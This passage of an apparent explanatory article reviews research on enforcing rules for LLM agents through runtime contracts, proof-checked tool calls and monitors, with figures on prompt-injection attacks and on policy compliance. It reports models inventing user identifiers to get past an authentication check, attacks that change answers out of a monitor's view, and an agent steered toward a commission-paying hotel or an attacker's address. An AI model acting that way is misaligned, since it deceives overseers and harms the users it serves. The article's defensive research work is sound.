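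The 98% may not carry over to other runs. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from 23 models, the same contracts caught about 75% of them. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the contracts caught 55% of 95 runs. They attribute the misses to rules the contracts lacked, because correcting the most important test's results raised the share caught by only 0.3 percentage points.

They also replayed recorded prompt-injection attacks on 22 models. The contracts blocked actions aimed at a recipient who appeared only in a tool's output and whom the task gave no reason to contact. This lowered the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. But the benchmark's reference data helped identify legitimate recipients, and a real company would need another way to identify them. In 82% of the missed attacks, the agent made no malicious tool call. For example, some attacks only changed its written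 answer, which a monitor of tool calls can't prevent.

### A proof with every call

Writing a safe rule about calls requires foreseeing every situation in which a permitted call could do harm. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), the parties instead state what must always be true, and the agent must prove that each call keeps it true. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is valid.

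In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three hotel nights and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7. The Airlock holds the agency's 300-euro fee until the agent proves the work is complete.

Let C(s) mean that state s satisfies these constraints. For each call, the agent has to prove:

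for every state s that matches what the agent can see and satisfies C, and every state s′ that the tool's model allows during the call, C(s′) holds

The tool's model describes everything the tool might do, including charging the full permitted amount or never returning. Suppose the agent has committed 900 euros and wants to book a hotel for up to 1,200. The total could reach 2,100, so the statement is false and the agent can't prove it. The agent can prove the statement for a booking of up to 1,100.

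In the paper's illustrative session, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, and later to send the passport to an address from a malicious email. The Airlock rejects both calls, and it does not need to detect the conflict of interest or the attack to do so. The scheme can also express rules about the order of actions, because the state can include a history. "No refund before authorization" then means that every refund on record has an earlier authorization.

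The guarantee depends on seven conditions:

| Condition | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The proof checker accepts only valid proofs | The checker has a bug |
| Each tool's model covers every state that can occur during a call | A booking site adds a fee that the model omits |
| A control routine starts the contract in a permitted state and keeps it in one between calls | The routine waits until the deadline has passed |
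| The Airlock runs as specified | It changes the amount after checking the proof |
| The records describe the world correctly | A hotel cancels a room that the records show as held |
| The constraints are enough for the protection the parties want | The budget covers hotels but not flights |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent also has the family's card number |

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that under these conditions the protection lasts from the start of the contract until it closes. This holds for every agent, even a hostile one, because none of the conditions concerns how the agent reasons. But the conditions may be uncertain. If each of the seven held with probability 99%, all seven would hold with probability at least 93%, by the worst-case formula for chains.

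The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish the job, because checking each step can't ensure that a request eventually gets an answer. It can enforce a deadline, however. If the travel contract is still open when its 30 days run out, the control routine ends it and returns the 300 euros to the family.

The composition result lets developers reuse proofs. A payment module, for instance, has its own records, tools and models, along with proofs that the models cover what the tools do and that the records stay correct. These proofs remain valid alongside a booking module if using either module causes no changes in the other beyond those it already allows for while waiting. A merchant might charge for an earlier purchase while the agent is booking a hotel, so the payment module has to allow for that. (The quotient, by contrast, derives a contract for a part that doesn't exist yet.)

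This result helps with only two of the seven conditions, accurate models and correct records. Whoever writes the contract still has to show that its constraints are enough. If two payment providers share a budget of 2,000 euros, each module can keep its charges within its own recorded commitments, but the contract has to limit the sum of those commitments.

The proof assistant Lean has checked the paper's proofs. Ciliberto and colleagues leave practical evaluation to later work, so it is still unclear how often agents would find the required proofs in time.

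### Which properties have received attention

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing what agents do. Temporal logic was the most common formal basis, used in 13 studies. Only one study used a probabilistic method. Its system, ProbGuard, learns from earlier runs how likely an agent is to reach an unsafe state, and intervenes when the risk is too high. In household tasks, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent still completed 80% of its tasks.

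The count of one is probably too low. When Dantas and colleagues repeated their search, they found ten eligible studies the first had missed, including another probabilistic monitor. The work on contracts with hard and soft constraints isn't among the 38 either. Still, few researchers seem to state how often an agent must follow a rule, even though an agent's behaviour varies from run to run.

Dantas and colleagues also compared the properties that seven systems address. Five had explicit tests for the order of actions, and a sixth covered it in part. Only one system even partly checked whether credentials such as user identifiers were genuine. Only one had tests against adversaries, and only one even partly covered interactions between several agents. Two agents could therefore each perform their actions in the correct order and still cause harm together, for example by both refunding the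 same purchase.

### From a written policy to a formula

Companies write their policies in ordinary language, so someone has to translate them into formulas. Suppose a policy says that the shop pays a refund after approving it. The formula G(approve → F refund) allows the payment to come later, while G(approve → refund) requires it in the same step. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o made a mistake of this kind with an aerospace requirement, and it translated only 49 of 112 such requirements correctly. For a language that describes planning problems, Dantas and colleagues cite figures showing that 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations were well formed but only 24.8% had the right meaning.

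Newer models seem to do better. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, translate 15 requirements five times each. They concluded that such models are becoming viable assistants for this work, though the sample is small. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) tested models on 1,475 formulas and found that they failed more often on more structurally complex ones. Sentence length had a less consistent effect.

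Some errors can be detected without a reference translation. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) uses a model to translate a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, at least one step changed the meaning. But the check misses the error if the model misreads the rule in the same way both times.

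A policy can also omit a rule entirely. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) requires both coverage (every relevant requirement appears in the formal policy) and faithfulness (each formal rule has a requirement that justifies it). Its method numbers the requirements and links them to the rules in both directions, which exposes any requirement without a rule. A link doesn't show that the rule is right, so people still have to read it. For ContrAgent, a model drafted the contracts and people inspected them before use.

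### Recorded events and real effects

A monitor checks a trace of recorded events, which can differ from what happened. If a payment request times out, the trace may contain no successful refund even though the bank has paid the customer. An agent that tries again could pay twice without breaking a rule that allows one successful refund. The payment module of Ciliberto and colleagues avoids this problem by recording each instruction before sending it and keeping the record even if no answer arrives.

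An agent can also produce a required event without establishing the fact that the event is supposed to show. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, found that two small open models often invented user identifiers to get past an authentication step. A rule that only requires an authentication call before a refund would accept such a trace. A better rule would require the identifier to match something the user provided. Xiao and colleagues' tests can compare a field with a stored value, but they rely on the agent's software to report events accurately.

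### Following the rules and failing the task

An agent can follow the rules and still fail at its task. One that does nothing, for example, never pays an unauthorized refund, but more useful agents can fail this way too. Xiao and colleagues used ContrAgent to check recorded customer-service runs against 37 policy rules, with four attempts at each task. OpenAI's o4-mini followed all the rules in all four attempts on 92.1% of the retail tasks, but it reached the correct result in all four attempts on only 45.6%.

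The reverse also happens, and *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls it corrupt success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the correct result in all four attempts on 25–60% of tasks, depending on the domain, but on every one of those tasks it broke a rule in at least one attempt. Most of these violations were minor. The model wrote to the user and called a tool in the same turn, which the policies forbid. Without that rule, it completed 19–59% of tasks correctly and with no violations in all four attempts. A count of broken rules can therefore make an agent look much worse than it is if a formality counts as much as an unauthorized refund.

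These models are old, but newer agents also act too early. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tests whether an agent establishes every requirement before taking a consequential action. The best of ten combinations of model and agent software handled 67.2% of cases entirely correctly.

Blocking bad actions doesn't ensure that the agent finds good ones. In experiments by Sah and colleagues, the model that proposed the actions also checked them in a separate step. The checks intercepted forbidden actions in up to 94% of sessions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation. The setup was weak because the software let an action through after three rejections. Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), instead steers the model towards a permitted call as it writes the call. According to Dantas and colleagues, this raised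 GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task score from 66.1% to 70.6%.

Better enforcement doesn't help if the contract omits something the customer wants. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match. An agent could prove that every booking satisfies the contract and still arrange a trip that nobody can take. They suggest having another AI agent search for such cases before the parties sign, so that the customer could see the useless trip and add the missing clause.
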